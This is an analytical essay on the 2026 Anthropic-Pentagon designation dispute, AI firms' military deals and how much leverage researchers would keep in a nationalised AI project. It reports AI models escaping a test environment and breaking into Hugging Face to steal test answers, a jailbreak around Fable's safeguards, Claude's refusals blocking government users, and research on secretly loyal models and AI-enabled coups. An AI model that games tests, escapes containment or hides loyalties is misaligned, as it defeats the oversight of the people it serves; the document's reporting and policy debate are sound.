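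|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
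| Main ruling | 27 August: largely for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Court's view of the motive | Punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote the memorandum justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation. In it, he said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government also changed its reasons, first warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation and then, when the company showed that it could not, arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

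The appeals court took the danger of future versions of Claude seriously. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. (The California ruling describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.) According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that training restrictions into a model counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the company's motives. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected.

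Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

The two courts disagreed more about what the Pentagon was entitled to fear than about how Claude works. Anthropic's ban on the two uses existed only in the contract, but the company decides how each new model behaves, and nobody can fully check a model by inspecting it. The government's lawyers called such models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Sakharov had used his control over a bomb's design to reduce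 its fallout without asking Khrushchev's permission. AI developers have similar control over their models, and the D.C. ruling lets the government treat that control as grounds for excluding them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government opposed the request, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The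 court had announced no decision by late November.

The second designation remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep complying with it. The California injunction still blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude, but the Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

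### What other companies and their employees did

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the limits OpenAI published in July. OpenAI's contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI also said that companies should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone".

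Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) relays the BBC's account that the government may use the models for any lawful purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". This limit is looser than Anthropic's, since much depends on what counts as appropriate and who decides. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX/xAI also have clearance to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

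In late February several hundred people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their employers to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Both companies still made deals, though both deals mention those uses. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned in a brief that the government's measures would discourage professionals from discussing the technology's dangers. Judge Lin cited the brief in the ruling as evidence of harm to public debate.

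Google's employees had been more successful in 2018. The company was then helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

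Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. Several DeepMind scientists and engineers resigned over military work in 2026, but there was no sign that the company changed course. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for it to deploy AI responsibly in classified settings. Cameron Chell, who runs a drone company, told Dennis that he admired the protesters' position but thought it would be irresponsible to hold back while adversaries pushed ahead. Google also has more to lose by refusing than it did in 2018, because its competitors already have agreements and the Pentagon has shown it may punish a supplier that refuses.

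### Whether a willing competitor cancelled the leverage

Anthropic never agreed to drop its two limits, but they have little effect on a military that is replacing Claude with other companies' models. They may not have had much effect before, either. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the limits had never held up the military's use of Claude, so the dispute was mainly about what the Pentagon might want to do later.

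The Pentagon's other suppliers now have limits on the same two subjects, at least on paper. Hegseth had said in February that none of them had ever raised Anthropic's concerns. The public dispute may have made it harder for OpenAI and Google to sign without such terms, and easier for the Pentagon to accept them from companies that had not openly defied it. Or the new terms may be weak enough to leave every real decision to the Pentagon. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. If OpenAI's limits are as strict as they sound, the Pentagon accepted much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding, which would support Judge Lin's view that it was punishing criticism.

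The plan to replace Claude suggests that Anthropic had limited leverage. Its models had been the first from a leading AI company on the government's classified networks, and Trump allowed six months to remove them. The Pentagon evidently expected some disruption, but not enough to make it give in. Replacements were available, as they had been for the physicists who boycotted missile defence.

Anthropic had more bargaining power when it had something its competitors lacked. In April it announced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Within days, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Weeks after Hegseth called his decision on Anthropic final, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model, according to news reports cited by the Northern District of California. There is no sign, though, that the Pentagon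 offered to restore the two limits in return.

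## What leverage researchers would have in a nationalised AI project

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it owned Claude. In a nationalised AI project, a government would own or direct the development of the most capable AI systems, and researchers would have to argue with the government as its employees or contractors. The United States had no publicly known project of this kind at the end of 2026, so any estimate of researchers' leverage is a forecast.

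### Control without ownership

A government can control AI development to very different degrees:

| Degree of control | What the state can do | American example by late 2026 | What the builders keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and regulation | Buy on agreed terms; require safety tests | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic | Ownership and the right to refuse a contract |
| Compelled access | Make a company supply a model, or restrict who may use it | The June 2026 order on Mythos | Ownership, but not control over every use |
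| Direction of private laboratories | Decide what they train, who works on it and who gets it | None | Private employers, who may argue on their behalf |
| Full ownership | Decide everything, within the law | None | The right to resign, and whatever the law gives them |

The Mythos order showed how much control a government can have over a model it does not own. In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against that use. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, 2026). *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the company's statement that this included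 its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that recalling models for such flaws would essentially halt new releases across the industry. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix it. Two and a half weeks later, the Commerce Department lifted the export controls. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable (quoted in Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). OpenAI limited the release of its new model after a similar request.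 NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

The government had therefore used a letter to bar some of the people who built the model from accessing it. But it still relied on Anthropic to make the model acceptable, and it did not take the model over or force anyone to build another.

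The government might be able to go further under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a president could also use the Act to control the supply of computing power. If the state's project took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a leading model, which would be close to nationalisation without the government buying any companies. Whether the Act allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed.

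### Who wants nationalisation

The Trump administration has shown little interest in owning AI companies. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to let independent auditors assess their systems. Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the announcement did not specify the group's authority, and that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

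Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the force is supposed to consult: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Researchers are not on the list, so they would presumably have to speak through their employers.

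Others want the state to do much more. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Such a programme need not involve taking over companies, but *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) does call for that, arguing that oligarchs should not control what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that even Dario Amodei says he is uncomfortable with private companies building AI, though he prefers joint governance to control by the government alone.

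*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), makes one of the most detailed cases against nationalisation. Bostrom wants companies to develop AGI under government rules, with shareholders all over the world and legal barriers to expropriation. An American state project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. On a scale from 0, where everyone has an equal stake, to 1, where one person owns everything, he puts such a project at 0.96, even if all Americans shared equally in it, and world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are very unequal, and the gap between them is small. For researchers, it matters more that under his proposal a company with its own owners and lawyers would still stand between them and the president.

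### Whether the Manhattan Project is a good model

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the wartime project had a single purpose, a bomb, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Knowledge of how to build it has also been spreading around the world since 2017, so locking it up would probably fail. They add that secret, military development would destroy public trust and provoke China. They would rather copy the Apollo programme, which cost about the same share of national income, some 0.4 per cent a year, but was public and run by civilians. (Apollo also had a single target, and beating the Soviet Union was much of the point, so it is not an ideal model either.)

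Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. The harm from a nuclear weapon follows directly from an order to launch it, whereas the harm from an AI model comes after a company releases it to the public, from what other people do with it.

These criticisms are right about AI as a whole, and they weaken any prediction that its builders will be as powerless as the Chicago scientists. AI is spread across many companies and countries, so researchers have other places to work and the public knows much more about what they are doing. But a nationalised project would be an attempt to undo those differences. If a government put the best researchers and most of the chips behind a security fence, the wartime comparison would become more accurate.

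### Why they might have more leverage

Few people know how to train the largest models, and several rich companies compete to hire them. Many own shares in those companies, and by June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell stock to the public. Researchers with valuable shares can afford to resign, whereas some of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues told him they feared for their careers. But researchers might also stay in their jobs to avoid losing unvested shares.

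Unlike Rotblat, AI researchers can also explain publicly why they left. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, attracted wide attention in 2026 by warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), a hostile column, complains that such warnings have become "a route to celebrity and political influence". It also asks, fairly, which decisions endangered people and what the evidence is. Anyone bound by secrecy, even at a private company, would find those questions hard to answer.

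AI researchers also stay necessary for longer than the Los Alamos physicists did. Once the physicists had delivered a bomb, the Air Force could drop it without their help. An AI model keeps needing repairs as people find new ways to misuse it. In the Mythos affair, for example, the Commerce Department could order the model off but left the repairs to Anthropic. A rival will also probably have a better model within months, so a government that lost its researchers could keep using the models it had, but they would soon fall behind.

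### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Researchers at rival companies have already shown they can act together. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

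The signers of the open letter that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

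A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, compared with Szilárd's 70. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. But 267 of the 1,134, nearly a quarter, did not give their names, even though some of their own bosses had endorsed the same position. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

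The letter is therefore good evidence that researchers can organise quickly across competing companies, but weak evidence that they can make an employer do something it does not want to do. The signatories did not threaten to stop work. The open letter on military use earlier in the year was a harder test, because companies would have had to give up business to comply. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed it, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, and both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway.

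The idea of pacing spread after July. On 4 September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on it, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Later that month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went beyond the employees' statement and wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. The White House, to which the employees had addressed their statement, gave them much less support. Trump said that "negative forces" were behind the warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The companies promised in the September accord to keep their systems from hacking others, but the accord has no apparent legal force.

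### Why they might have less

Nearly everyone who signed the July letter worked for a private company. Inside a state project, they would probably need security clearances, which the government could withdraw, as it did with Oppenheimer. Congress could also extend its 1946 rule for atomic weapons to AI, so that certain facts would be secret no matter who discovered them. A researcher who resigned could then say that something was wrong but not what it was.

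Foreign researchers would be in the weakest position because, as lawyers at Greenberg Traurig point out, export rules can treat letting a foreign employee use a controlled model as exporting it. Refugees did much to start the Manhattan Project and led much of the dissent within it. A project that kept foreigners out would lose skilled people, including some of those most likely to object.

Federal employment offers less job protection than it used to. In June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 career posts, nearly all senior, into a new class whose holders are easier to dismiss, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Trump on Schedule Policy/Career*. The order covers people who make policy, and nothing in it concerns AI laboratories. But the leaders of a state AI project might well fall into that class, and a worried researcher would have to work through them.

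The government would also not need the researchers' consent each time it used what they had made. The Pentagon could already run its installed copies of Claude without Anthropic seeing what it asked. Researchers who believe they are in a race may not want to use the leverage they have. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". Fear of a German bomb persuaded many physicists to accept conditions they disliked.

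### When AI does the research

The greatest threat to researchers' leverage is that AI may soon do their work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems can do those people's jobs and obey whoever controls them, refusal is no longer a check on a small group seeking power. The argument is about coups, but it applies equally to a lawful project whose staff object to how the state uses their work.

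A simple model shows how much difference automation could make. Suppose AI supplies a share *a* of a project's output, and people supply the rest. If a share *r* of the people refuse to work and nobody replaces them, the project takes 1/(1 − *r*(1 − *a*)) times as long:

| Share of output from AI | Half the staff refuse | All the staff refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times as long | Never finished |
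| Half | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| Nine-tenths | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |

If AI did nine-tenths of the work, even a unanimous strike would lengthen a ten-month project by only about a month. But this assumes that AI can carry on at the same rate without people. If it has to wait for them to choose experiments and check results, losing half the staff would still halve the project's speed, however much of the work AI does in between.

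The evidence from 2026 fits both possibilities. Anthropic reported in June that Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to its own software, so on that measure *a* is already high. But writing code is only part of research, and the company still employed people to direct the work. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that AI's growing role in improving itself was one of his two reasons for calling for pacing. Researchers probably still have considerable leverage, then, but it is shrinking quickly. The timing is also against them, because a government is most likely to take over AI development once the systems are powerful enough to alarm it, and by then the systems may be doing most of the research.

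The people who make a project's models work would keep their leverage until AI could replace them. Those who check whether the models are safe could lose theirs sooner, because the project can continue without them if its leaders are willing to take the risk. The Hugging Face break-in is a good reason to keep safety staff, but a government that believed it was losing a race might not be persuaded.

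### Building influence in beforehand

If researchers' bargaining power is going to fall, they would do best to turn it into legal rights while they still have it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a state project is a good idea, but lists safeguards that such a project should have. The most ambitious is a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of what models are permitted to do. The General Advisory Committee also had a basis in law, but it could only advise, and Truman overruled it on the hydrogen bomb. A board with a veto would be much stronger, but it would mainly control development. A president could accept all its rulings on training and still use the finished model in ways that the board opposed.

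Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a channel for dissent that would have to resolve complaints as well as record them. A representative would speak for the researcher, who could then stay anonymous. Current law protects some whistleblowers who reveal a "substantial and specific danger". The proposal would extend this protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This matters because nobody can prove such a danger in advance.

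For emergencies, the model is CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials at the same time. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under one. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it. A system like this might have got Szilárd's petition past General Groves, but the office that sent the messages could still have stopped it. Researchers would need a route that no single superior controls, preferably one that also reaches Congress.

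Published rules of use would give staff and courts a standard for judging the government's conduct. Rules set by statute would be stronger than rules set by executive order, such as Ford's on herbicides, because a later president could revoke an order, while changing a statute takes an act of Congress. Requiring two agencies to agree before the military gets a new model would make it harder for one official to push a decision through. The Atomic Energy Commission's custody of the bomb divided authority in this way, but that division disappeared under Eisenhower with hardly any change in the law.

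Researchers could also train limits into the models, so that a system refuses to help with, say, mass surveillance or a coup. This is the only safeguard here that might still work after AI has replaced most of the staff, because the AI would be the one refusing. But the model's owner can order the limit removed, and if AI can do the retraining, no human engineer has to agree. The D.C. Circuit has already treated trained-in restrictions as a reason to exclude a supplier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that developers could secretly make a system loyal to themselves. Officials could not tell a hidden safeguard from a hidden loyalty without inspecting the model, so any such limits should be public and open to outside audit.

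### Whether engineers should have a veto

All these proposals face the objection that elected governments should decide how a country uses its most powerful technology. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, least of all under the head of the company that is winning. An article in *The American Conservative* suggests that slower development would protect the established companies, and notes that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Researchers are also unelected, and those who own shares in their employers have the same conflict of interest.

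The objection that researchers' leverage would weaken democratic control is strongest against a veto over policy. It does not justify making anyone work on a project against their conscience, or keeping Congress ignorant. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, so voters could hardly have controlled it. A researcher who warns Congress about a danger that project leaders have concealed makes democratic control easier.

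Hastings-Woodhouse would give technical staff an emergency power to halt development themselves if they saw a serious risk, but a group of engineers could abuse it to obstruct a policy they disliked. A time limit would address much of this concern. For example, staff could stop a training run for a few days, after which it would resume unless the board or an elected official confirmed the pause.
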